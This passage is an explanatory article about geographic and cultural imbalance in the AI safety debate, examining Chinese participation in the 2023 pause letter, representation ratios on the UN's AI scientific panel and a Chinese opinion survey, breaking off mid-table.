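# Who takes part in the AI safety debate: geographic and cultural imbalance, and the absence of Chinese researchers and companies

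## The 2023 letters and the question of who was missing

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure or loss of human control. It was a specialist subject for years before becoming a public debate in 2023. Scientists, company heads and campaigners have since carried on much of that debate through open letters, expert panels and government summits. Most participants have come from North America and Europe. Comparatively few have come from China, which has the largest AI industry outside the United States, or from most countries in Africa, Latin America and the rest of Asia.

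The best-known case is the open letter of March 2023, now usually known as the pause letter, which called for a six-month halt in training the most powerful AI systems. The common claim that China did not take part is partly wrong, and it leads people to look for explanations of an absence that was only partial.

### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that a group of scientists and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up in 2014 to campaign against large-scale risks from technology, organised the letter. It is dated 22 March 2023 but became news on 29 March. Earlier that month, the American company OpenAI had released GPT-4, the language model that was the letter's benchmark.

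The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit whether the labs followed them. Other AI research could continue. The letter also called on policymakers to take longer-term measures, including new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

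"More powerful than GPT-4" had no agreed measure. Two days after the letter made the news, its organiser, the Future of Life Institute, answered critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It proposed using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for power, so that a pause could cover every run above some threshold. It also wrote that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors". The threshold would therefore have affected only a handful of labs, although the letter's wording covered every AI lab in the world.

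The pause did not happen. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), a news report published about six months later, describes the work as "still charging ahead", but says that the letter deepened public unease and that regulators from Europe to China hurried to finish AI rules. It is hard to say how much of that hurry the letter caused. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text or images) within two weeks of the first headlines, which seems too little time for officials to have written them.

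### How the institute collected the names

The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and with the heads of several non-governmental organisations that work on AI. According to the institute, the other signatories had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when asked to sign.

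Weeks before publishing the letter, the institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a student paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that has not been peer reviewed. After publication, anyone could add their name through a form on the website. The page lists versions of the text in English, French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but none in Chinese.

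Because signatures were collected this way, readers cannot tell from the list alone whether someone missing from it read the letter and declined to sign, or was never invited and never came across the form.

Someone shared the letter on social media before the Future of Life Institute was ready, and pranksters added false signatures that the institute had to remove, Tech Policy Press reported at the time. The false signatures included those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping. The institute then tightened its checks. In its general description of how it handles signatures, it lists email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review.

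Counts of the signatures differ. On the first day, Kahn (2023) reported over 1,100 in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Struckman and Kupiec put the total at over 50,000 in under two months. A year after publication, Aguirre (2024), one of the institute's founders, wrote of "more than 30,000 individuals" in *The Pause Letter*, and in August 2026 the organiser's page showed 31,810. None of these sources explains the gap. The higher figure most likely included names that later failed the checks, so 31,810 is the safer number.

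Signing did not mean full agreement either. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 people, mostly early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. Almost none had signed with much hope of an actual pause, and most wanted to draw the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told them that he "disagreed with almost every line". The two students acknowledge that their sample is small and limited to people who chose to reply. Still, if people signed without fully agreeing, the lack of a signature was probably weak evidence of dissent.

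On 30 May 2023 a second American non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*, or extinction statement. It said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a pause or any particular rule, and the Center later described the statement's purpose as establishing a consensus about the risks. The Center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as professors from Chinese universities.

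### Who in China was absent, and who was not

Some people in China did sign the pause letter. *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, a report in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, quotes academics and start-up founders from the mainland and Hong Kong who signed it. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance in China, also mentions that "some Chinese professionals" took part, but gives no number.

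China's leading AI companies did not join, and several of their executives spoke against the idea within a day. China Daily (2023) collected the reactions from 30 March, most of them from the Boao Forum, a yearly conference of business and political leaders in Hainan. A senior vice-president of iFlytek, best known for speech recognition, did not want GPT-4 technology to stop or slow down. An executive vice-president of the search company Baidu, which had just launched a rival to ChatGPT, urged Chinese firms to act soon instead of thinking too much.

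On 3 April an opinion column in the state-run China Daily, *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), backed the letter and called for a "suspension button" for giant AI systems. A column in an English-language state newspaper is not government policy, but this one shows that the state press did not simply follow the companies. It is therefore difficult to speak of a single Chinese reaction, even in the first week.

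The American response to the pause letter looked more like the Chinese one than the common account suggests, because in both countries individuals signed while the heads of some of the most important developers did not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the leading figures who did not sign, as Fortune (2023) noted when he signed the extinction statement two months later. Engineers from Meta and Google did sign the pause letter, as did the founder of Stability AI, a smaller developer, according to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'* (2023), a press notice on the Washington think tank's website.

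It is also not certain that the letter applied to Chinese companies. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, said on Weibo that Chinese firms were two years behind GPT-4 (Liu, 2023, *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*). If he was right, no Chinese company had a training run to stop in March 2023. Chinese companies could have endorsed the demand or promised to observe the limit later, but they could not have paused as OpenAI could.

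Individual Chinese academics and founders were willing to sign a foreign organisation's demand, but no leading Chinese AI company was. China was therefore not entirely absent, and the narrower question is why individuals signed when the companies did not. It also has to be established whether those individuals were few or many for a country as prominent in AI research as China.

### Participation, representation and influence

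People who complain that a group is "missing" from a debate tend not to distinguish between participation, representation and influence. Participation is being present and able to speak or sign. Representation is how a group's share of the people present compares with its share of a wider population, such as all people or all AI researchers. Influence is having an effect on the result.

Suppose that a professor in Wuhan signs the pause letter at the end of March 2023, and that hers is one of two Chinese names among the first hundred. She has participated, but if Chinese researchers make up, say, a fifth of the world's AI researchers, they are badly under-represented with 2% of those names. She has also had no influence on the wording, which the institute settled before she saw it. If twenty of the hundred names had been Chinese, Chinese researchers would have been proportionally represented,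 but the wording would have been the same.

An institution can also have influence without taking part in the debate. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, did not need to sign anything to affect what Chinese labs could release.

### The kinds of Chinese actor

"China" in this debate covers at least five kinds of organisation, with different freedoms and different things to lose.

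Companies build most of the models that the public uses. In the spring of 2023, the prominent Chinese ones were Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek, 360 and SenseTime, followed by a first wave of start-ups. DeepSeek, now among the best known abroad, did not yet exist. A frontier AI company is one that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day, and the term fits some Chinese companies in 2026 much better than it fitted any of them in 2023.

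The Chinese participants who appear most often at international meetings and on open letters come from universities, most prominently Tsinghua and Peking University in Beijing. A professor can usually sign in a personal capacity, which a chief executive can hardly do. Hong Kong's universities work under a different legal system, and both Western and Chinese accounts are inconsistent about whether they count their staff with the mainland's.

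State-backed laboratories, which fall between the universities and the government, include institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhijiang Lab in Hangzhou. Learned societies, such as the China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, have scientists and engineers as members, hold conferences and publish professional guidance.

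Chinese regulators decide what companies may offer, whatever those companies think of a letter from California. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on 11 April 2023, days after Alibaba and SenseTime had presented their chatbot plans, and Fortune (2023) expected the rules to hold such companies back.

These groups overlap. Alibaba and Tencent founded the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, together with Zhijiang Lab and the national agencies for internet addresses and network emergencies. One researcher, who was lead author on the report on Chinese opinion, worked for both the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, part of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a separate body, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence. When someone with two affiliations signs an appeal, it is not always clear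 which institution, if any, endorses it.

### Why the missing names matter

For most petitions, it seems right that the organisers may write what they like, anyone may sign, and nobody expects the signatories to mirror the world's population. One might argue that an open letter is only a petition and should be treated the same way.

The pause letter and the extinction statement made larger claims. In the pause letter, the institute warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked whether "we" should risk losing control of "our civilization". It added that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This is a claim about who has the right to decide, and it raises the question of who "we" are. The extinction statement called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. Both organisers wrote in the name of humanity, including people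 in countries that had nothing to pause because no company there could train such a system.

The pause letter also required that the pause be verifiable and include all key actors. That would need the consent of every lab near the threshold, or of a government able to compel them. With Chinese companies two years behind, the organisers could perhaps leave that difficulty for later, but it would grow as those companies caught up.

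China came up in the arguments of 2023, mostly as a rival. The Center for Data Innovation, which is backed by Cisco, eBay and Google, warned against "allowing China to gain an advantage", as ITIF recorded on the day the letter made the news. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ addressed the more general worry about other countries, saying that six months was too short for them to catch up. That may have reassured American readers, but it would have given a lab in Beijing little reason to think anyone was asking for its agreement.

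## Measuring who takes part

In the invented case of the professor in Wuhan, Chinese researchers had 2% of the names and made up 20% of the field, so they had a tenth of the names that their numbers would suggest. Dividing one share by the other in this way gives the representation ratio:

R = (share of the list) / (share of the reference group)

At R = 1, a country appears on the list in proportion to its size. It is under-represented if R is below 1 and over-represented if R is above 1. The main difficulty is choosing the reference group, because a country's size can be measured by its population, its vote among governments, its computers or its scientists.

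### China on the UN's scientific panel

Short lists with stated nationalities are the easiest to check. One example is the membership list of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026 to report on the technology's opportunities and risks. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists two Chinese nationals among the 40 members (5%): Song Haitao, and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs Zhijiang Lab (the UN spells it Zhejiang Lab).

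China has about 1.4 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 17%, which gives R = 5/17 = 0.29. It is also one of 193 UN member states, which gives R = (2/40) / (1/193) = 9.65. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts China's share of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers at 15%, and the American share at 75%. By that measure, R for China is 5/15 = 0.33.

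China thus has less than a third of the seats that its population would justify, a third of the number that its computing power would justify, and almost ten times the number that its single vote in the General Assembly would justify. Someone could use the same two names to argue either that the UN had slighted China or that it had favoured it.

China and the United States each have two members on the panel, but they differ on other measures. The panel also reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in all other countries combined. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) attributes 69.7% of AI-related patents to China and 14.2% to the United States.

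| Reference group | China's share | R for China | US share | R for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 17% | 0.29 | 4% | 1.2 |
| UN member states | 0.5% | 9.65 | 0.5% | 9.65 |
| Power of the largest known AI supercomputers | 15% | 0.33 | 75% | 0.07 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 33% | 0.15 | 55% | 0.09 |
| AI patents | 70% | 0.07 | 14% | 0.35 |

Relative to population, the United States has about its fair share of the panel and China is badly underrepresented. Relative to computing power, the United States is far less well represented than China, but relative to patents, China is less well represented.

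A country can have a low ratio even if nobody excluded it. The panel's rules allow at most two members of any nationality, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so China could have held no more than 5% of the seats. China and India would each have needed seven seats to match their share of the world's population, and India has one.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, but the UN's published totals do not break the applicants down by country. A country without a member may therefore have had fifty unsuccessful candidates or none. A name missing from the pause letter is similarly ambiguous. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, describes the members as "selected across 140 countries", but that figure refers to the applicants. The members have 37 nationalities,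 according to the list in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States and one from each of the other countries.

The list is so short that the ratio for a single small country means very little. One seat is 2.5% of the panel, so any country with a member is over-represented among the 193 states, and the 156 countries without one all have a ratio of zero. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with fewer than 50,000 people and one member, has a population ratio of over 4,000. Grouping countries gives a more useful ratio. Eight members, or 20% of the panel, are African nationals. Africa has 54 of the 193 member states, which gives R = 0.7, and just under a fifth of the world's people, which gives slightly more than 1. Africans therefore have about as many seats as one would expect from their population, which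 is rare in this field.

The reference group should depend on what the people on the list claim to be doing. Population seems the natural comparison if they are appealing in the name of humanity. If they are demanding that laboratories stop training large models, computing power is probably better, because the people who run the computers would have to comply. The pause letter did both, so no single ratio could show whether its list of signatories was balanced.

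### Where the computing-power shares come from

UN News (2026) and Tanner and colleagues both repeat the 75% and 15% figures as shares of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gave the same figures more than a year before the panel did and is most likely their original source.

They searched company announcements, existing lists and the web for computer systems that could train large AI models. A system qualified if, when it started up, it had at least 1% of the leading machine's performance. To compare countries, they added together 470 of these systems. They estimated that the collection covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025. It therefore contains roughly 500 large AI supercomputers for which they found public information, not the 500 largest in existence. The panel wrote "largest-known" in the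 body of its report but dropped "known" from the summary, and news coverage followed the summary.

Pilz and colleagues nevertheless think the distribution is broadly representative, though they warn that country shares may change dramatically as the stock of machines grows. The performance of the leading systems had been doubling every nine months, so a snapshot from March 2025 was already old when the panel used it in July 2026. They also point out that people in other countries may use a machine, because owners rent out capacity over the internet. If a company in Shanghai rented processors in Virginia, those processors would count toward the American share.

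Despite these doubts, China is almost certainly under-represented on the UN panel relative to its share of computing power, although the ratio of 0.33 could be quite inaccurate. Its two seats out of 40 would be proportional only if its share were 5%, a third of the estimate. Pilz and colleagues suspect that Chinese owners have grown more secretive, but do not believe that this has hurt the coverage of their data. If it has, China's true share is higher and its ratio lower.

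### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

One often-cited count covers governments rather than individuals. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an advisory body that the UN Secretary-General formed in October 2023, examined which of the 193 UN member states had endorsed a selection of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries were parties to all of them, and 118 were parties to none.

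Two of the seven were sets of AI principles from 2019, one from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the other from the G20 group of large economies. Two more were the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024, and a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI. The last three were a 2023 statement by ministers of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, and two declarations from the first two AI safety summits, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the Seoul Ministerial Declaration of 2024.

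Between the two extremes were 68 countries, of which only 24 were parties to three or more initiatives. The absences fall very unevenly by region:

| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

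The advisory body chose the initiatives itself. According to the OECD (2025), its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. They later recommended a new scientific panel and a new policy dialogue at the UN, so a finding that initiatives elsewhere leave out most countries supported their case. That is no reason to distrust the tally, but a different sample of initiatives could have given a very different number.

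The seven countries with a full score are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. These are the members of the G7, and one of the seven items was a statement by G7 ministers, so no other country could have scored seven. Two countries scored six. If only members count as parties to the statement, it must be the item those two lacked, and leaving it out would raise the number of countries in everything from seven to nine, which is still a small share of 193.

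The figure of 118 absent countries is more sensitive to what is counted. The advisory body left out the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. It disclosed this in a footnote. Almost every state belongs to the organizations that adopted those texts, so including even one of them would probably have brought the number of absentees close to zero. The advisory body also did not count a country as involved merely because the European Union or the African Union was. These choices are defensible if the aim is to find out how far smaller clubs of countries reach, but the result then measures exclusion from such clubs, not from all discussion of AI.

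The count is nearly useless for measuring China's participation. China is very unlikely to be among the 118 because it belongs to the G20, and it cannot be among the seven because it is not in the G7. The figure is mainly about Africa, Latin America, and the poorer parts of Asia.

Later writers have tended to drop the qualifications. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) describes the sample of seven as "all the current significant global AI governance initiatives". In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel, citing the UN's trade and development agency, wrote that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". The panel used the present tense and did not mention the sample or its date.

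Tanner and colleagues report that all 193 UN member states had a place at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva that same month. They also report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, and that Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, had reached 24 signatories. A new count that included the Geneva meeting would find no country absent from every initiative. Whether China or the United States appeared to take part more would depend largely on whose organisations were counted.

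### Lists that Chinese organisers draw up

Chinese-organised lists, by contrast, lean towards Chinese institutions. In November 2025 the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a study led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Its list of experts and contributors covers 44 organisations, 34 of them in mainland China or Hong Kong.

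China accounts for 77% of the list, about 4.5 times its share of the world's population. Without the three Hong Kong universities, its share is still 70%. The list also includes contributors from Germany, Britain, Brazil, Russia and Sri Lanka, but none from an American university or an American developer of AI models.

One list is thin evidence, and a study hosted by a Chinese organisation differs from a petition that anyone can sign. Still, the list suggests that some of the imbalance in Western appeals arises because organisers start with the people they know. It would be sensible to check how few Chinese names appear on a comparable list that nobody had a political reason to avoid joining, before attributing the shortage to politics or to a lack of interest in the risks.

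### Papers, patents and researchers

When scientists sign an appeal, the natural comparison is with other scientists. The available country figures mostly describe AI research in general. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (Chan, Okolo and colleagues, 2021) cites a ranking of countries by their publications at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2020. The United States dominated the ranking, and China came second. The highest-ranked country in Latin America, Africa or Southeast Asia was Vietnam, in 27th place. Eight of the top ten institutions were American.

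That ranking is six years old, and the order further down may well have changed. Much more recently, Okolo and Raji found that most of the Global Majority is still under-represented at the main conferences. They use the term for economically marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania, and they treat China as an exception because it publishes a large share of AI research.

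None of these figures separates safety research from other AI research, and none shows which countries' donors and governments pay for safety work. A country's share of safety researchers may differ from its share of all AI researchers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese institutions employed 20% of the world's AI researchers but only 5% of those who work on safety, and that 2% of the signatures on an appeal came from them. R would be 0.1 when measured against all AI researchers, but 0.4 when measured against safety researchers. A ratio of 0.1 suggests that something kept many researchers from signing. At 0.4, much of the shortage would have arisen earlier, when students chose their subjects and funders chose their projects, and a better-organised letter would have done little about that part.

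### Employer and origin

A researcher who earned her first degree in Beijing and now works for an AI company in San Francisco counts as American by employer and Chinese by education, and could be either by nationality. Open letters usually list signatories' employers, so people like her add to the American total, and a reader looking for Chinese institutions will miss them.

The American share of the UN panel depends heavily on whether members are counted by nationality or by employer. The panel's list gives nationalities, and most of the biographies also name an employer. Two members are American citizens. Eight hold posts at American universities, including the Senegalese scientist Adji Bousso Dieng at Princeton, the Iranian Hoda Heidari at Carnegie Mellon and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who also teaches at Columbia. Three more work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The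 American share is 5% by nationality, 20% by university post and at least 27.5% once employees of American-owned companies are included.

China's share is the same whether members are counted by nationality or by workplace. The UN's page lists no employer for Song, but Fudan University's *UN Unveils 40 Candidates for the International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) identifies him as president of the Shanghai Institute of AI, so both Chinese members work in China, and no foreign member appears to work there. China and the United States have the same number of members by nationality, but the United States has at least four times as many by workplace.

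The count by nationality, which made Africa look well represented for its population, overstates how far African institutions take part. Of the eight Africans, three hold their listed posts at universities in Switzerland, Canada and the United States. A fourth divides his time between Burkina Faso and Luxembourg, and a fifth runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Working abroad or for a foreign company need not make them worse advocates for African concerns, and some would say that a professor at Princeton gets a better hearing.

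The same goes for the literature on the subject. Chan and colleagues worked at institutions in Montreal and the United States when they wrote about the exclusion of the Global South. Raji is a Nigerian lawyer studying for a doctorate in Illinois, and Okolo's organisation is in Washington. A database that sorted papers by affiliation would list both works as entirely North American. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad, and if that is roughly right, the problem is large. A careful count would report both employer and origin, because employers are the better guide to which institutions will support an appeal, while origin is more informative about whose experience went into it.

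### Unchecked names and missing languages

False signatures distort the numerator of a country's share. Pranksters put Xi Jinping's name on the pause letter. Anyone counting Chinese signatories would have caught that one, but an invented engineer at a real Chinese company is much harder to spot. A few such entries make little difference on a list of 30,000 names, but among the first hundred, where journalists look for well-known people, each one shifts a country's share by a percentage point. Email verification solves only part of this, because it shows that somebody controls an address but not where that person lives or whether the stated employer is real.

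Language can distort measurements of who takes part. The UN panel notes that tests of AI systems cover only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, and that evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. Someone who searches only in English for people who have warned about AI will miss those who did so in Chinese or Portuguese, and will underestimate how much people in their countries take part in the debate.

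When the reference group comes from an English-only source, the error runs in the opposite direction, and a country can look better represented than it is. For example, a country might have 20% of the world's researchers, but if half of them publish only in their own language, an English-only database would put its share at roughly 10%. If the country holds 5% of the seats on a panel, its true ratio of seat share to researcher share is 0.25, but the database would make it 0.5.

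### Seats and influence

An accurate count of seats can still mislead about who has a say. The UN panel has two American members, the maximum for one country, but they serve as individuals, so their membership does not mean that the United States supports the panel. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, a notice from the UN information centre UNRIC, reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's appointment and that the appointment drew an objection on grounds of overreach. A table of members' nationalities would leave this out and show the United States as fully engaged.

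Chan and colleagues argue more broadly that including people from poorer countries in AI development does little about inequality unless those people also gain power over what gets built. One of their examples is a 2020 study of 62 AI laboratories that belonged to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Of these laboratories, 68% were outside the United States, but 68% of the staff were inside it. The average foreign laboratory therefore had less than a quarter of the staff of the average American one. Four of the laboratories were in Africa and none in South America. The numbers will have changed since then, but it is still misleading to count offices, seats or signatures as if they all had equal weight.

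Some people also appear on more than one list. The Future of Life Institute consulted Yoshua Bengio on the pause letter, and he became one of the UN panel's two chairs in March 2026. A count by country includes him as a Canadian both times.

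## Who in China signed the pause letter, who refused, and what a survey found

China's representation ratio for the pause letter can't be calculated, because neither the Future of Life Institute nor the reporters who interviewed some of the Chinese signatories said how many there were. China has 17% of the world's population, so about 5,400 of the 31,810 signatories would have to be Chinese to match that share. Press reports from the spring of 2023 confirm five. The true number is almost certainly higher, since reporters only need to quote a few people. The five are mainly useful as evidence of who was willing to sign and why.

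### Five confirmed signatories

The most prominent of them is Zeng Yi, who usually publishes in English as Yi Zeng. In 2023 he was a researcher at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he directed a centre for AI ethics and governance. He also belonged to UNESCO's expert group on the ethics of AI. In *对话曾毅* ("A Conversation with Zeng Yi"), an interview for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily, Shen (沈, 2023) asked him why he had signed.

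Zeng answered that large generative models were developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He said companies were all building such models but few people talked about how to prevent harm, so it made sense to stop for six months and think. He did not expect six months to be enough, but thought it would be much better than no preparation.

He supported the pause even though he did not think GPT-4 was close to human intelligence. He told Shen that current AI was an information-processing tool that only looked intelligent. He worried about convincing fakes, and about people handing decisions to a tool that cannot bear responsibility for them.

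The other four names come from a South China Morning Post report of early April. Communications Today, an Indian trade publication, reprinted it as *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*, and that version gives their job titles. Zhang Yizhe, an associate professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, said he signed in support of the security concerns and hoped for a better system to coordinate the big companies' work on language models. He also expected many people to lose their jobs because of larger models, and he did not agree with everything in the letter.

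Zhao Yaxiong, a former Amazon employee and chief executive of the cloud-software start-up Tricorder Observability, objected to the new habit of having ChatGPT grade research papers about chatbots, because it meant people had already begun to let AI judge human work. Chen Yongli, founder of Edgenesis, a start-up for internet-connected devices, warned against taking ChatGPT's power lightly.

Alfonso Ngan, associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, talked mostly about teaching. His university was asking students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it worked out what to do about homework and assessment. The letter, however, asked for a pause in training AI, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) state that the demand did not extend to systems already on the market. Ngan may well have had other reasons for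 signing, but the ones he gave the newspaper had little to do with the letter's demand.

Cai Hengjin, a professor at Wuhan University's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, is probably a sixth signatory. He told the South China Morning Post that AI was advancing so fast that people had only "a couple of years" left. The Post then wrote that many "other" Chinese signatories shared his concerns, which implies that he had signed, but it never says so directly, so a strict count should leave him out. Apart from Zeng, he comes closest to the letter's central fear. He doubted that a smarter AI would keep any compassion for humans, and wanted people to use the remaining time to coach it to be good.

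None of the five worked for a company trying to build a rival to GPT-4. Three were academics, and the two entrepreneurs ran small firms in other parts of the software business. Signing would not have required any of them to stop a training run, and most could hope to gain something from a slower pace, such as time to rewrite exam rules. The same was true of most signatories outside China.

### What the companies said

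In its article on the executives' reactions, China Daily attributed the opposition to "leading Chinese tech companies" in general, but its quotations only partly support this. Du Lan of iFlytek rejected a pause outright, arguing that nobody can stop or reverse a technology once it has advanced. She added that developers should put more effort into making AI safe and controllable.

Shen Dou of Baidu was less explicit. Besides calling for speed, he advised companies to consider how AI could strengthen what they already did well, and he predicted that more than half of all people would one day work as "instructors" who guide AI. In the quoted remarks, he mentioned neither the letter nor a pause. He was speaking at a business forum and had a new chatbot to promote, so he might have said much the same without the letter. Baidu probably did not want to pause, but his remarks were not a formal refusal.

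The article names Alibaba and NetEase as companies that were developing similar models, but quotes no one from either. The company refusals of 2023 were therefore one clear statement from iFlytek, a vaguer one from Baidu and a social media post by the founder of 360. These reports show only that the other large developers did not sign.

Chinese academics were on both sides, with some joining business in opposing the letter. Justin Yifu Lin, an economist at Peking University, told the same forum that people should embrace technological change instead of worrying about it. Jin Xianmin, who researches quantum communication at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, opposed the letter in Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023), arguing that nobody should call a halt to technological progress. The article also quotes China's science minister on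 the need to handle the technology ethically, but he said this in February, before the letter existed.

### Zhou Hongyi's post

The most quoted Chinese opponent of the letter was Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360. English-language reports of his 30 March Weibo post all include his claim of a two-year lag behind GPT-4, but they differ on what he concluded from it.

Jiang reports in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI* that Zhou wrote a moratorium would not hinder China from developing its own language models. This is close to indifference, since a pause that binds only the leader does not harm those behind. Global Times instead reports him as saying that the "potential risks" of GPT-5 would not affect China's models, which sounds more like dismissing the danger. Liu also writes that he dismissed the letter's concerns.

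Still, Zhou clearly wanted China to press ahead. He called the lack of development the greatest risk to "security" in one translation and the greatest "insecurity" in another. Both words probably translate *anquan* (安全), which can mean either safety or security. An English reader therefore cannot tell whether he meant that without such models China would be vulnerable to other countries, that people would be less safe, or both. The first meaning is more likely, because his next point was about national competitiveness.

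Zhou still thought AI could be dangerous. Jiang reports that, in the same post, Zhou predicted that some version between GPT-6 and GPT-8 would become conscious and might evolve into a new species, and admitted that nobody had a definitive answer to the security problems. Shi (2023), in *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years*, reports that Zhou had gone further five weeks earlier, forecasting that ChatGPT would probably develop a self-awareness that threatened the human race by 2025 or 2026.

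By Zhou's own estimates, Chinese companies would match GPT-4 at about the time the American system became dangerous. His remark in March that it was "too early to worry" made sense for Chinese models but hardly for OpenAI's. Zhou sells security software and was building a language model, so he had a commercial interest in both messages. His case shows at least that a Chinese executive could describe AI as a threat to humanity and still reject a pause.

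### How false names reached the list

When the letter leaked early, the website's form was still adding new names to the public list before anyone had checked them. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, noticed this at once, and one copied the entry for Xi Jinping into the thread *FLI open letter*. The entry listed several of his foreign decorations and misspelled "People's Republic of China". Another commenter, who had once helped run a petition, recalled that its organisers had read every name before adding it.

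Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that the names of Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list while the letter was still under embargo, when journalists could see it but not yet report on it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute confirmed that both signatures were fake. Despite the tighter checks, Altman's name reappeared after the embargo ended, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared too. The institute kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones while it caught up on checking them. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop Dangerous AI Race Is a Huge Mess* also reports the false entries and the pause in the display.

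A count of Chinese names on the list in those days would have included people who had not signed and, once the institute stopped displaying new names, missed people who had. Nobody can say which error was larger. The institute vouched only for the names at the top of the list, which were unlikely to include less prominent signatories such as a lecturer from Nanjing.

Many different Chinese names look identical when written in the Latin alphabet without tone marks, and some people put the family name first while others put it last. A filter for duplicates could easily drop a real person, or a reader could mistake two people for one. Using surnames to identify signatories from China would also pull in engineers of Chinese descent who have never worked there.

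The Future of Life Institute calls a signature "verified" only if it has confirmed it through direct contact or the person has declared it publicly online. By that standard the five people above can be safely counted, because newspapers interviewed them as signatories. Counting this way gives a reliable minimum, but it favours people who are willing to talk to reporters and would miss someone who signed quietly and whose employer disliked the letter.

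### The survey of 566 people

Zeng did more than sign. Within a week of the letter becoming news, he and three colleagues at the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance and the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence had put an anonymous questionnaire online. By 4 April 2023, 566 people from most of China's provinces had completed it. The researchers published percentages, which convert into numbers of people as follows:

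| Answer on the pause | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training of systems above GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Do not believe that a pause would be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
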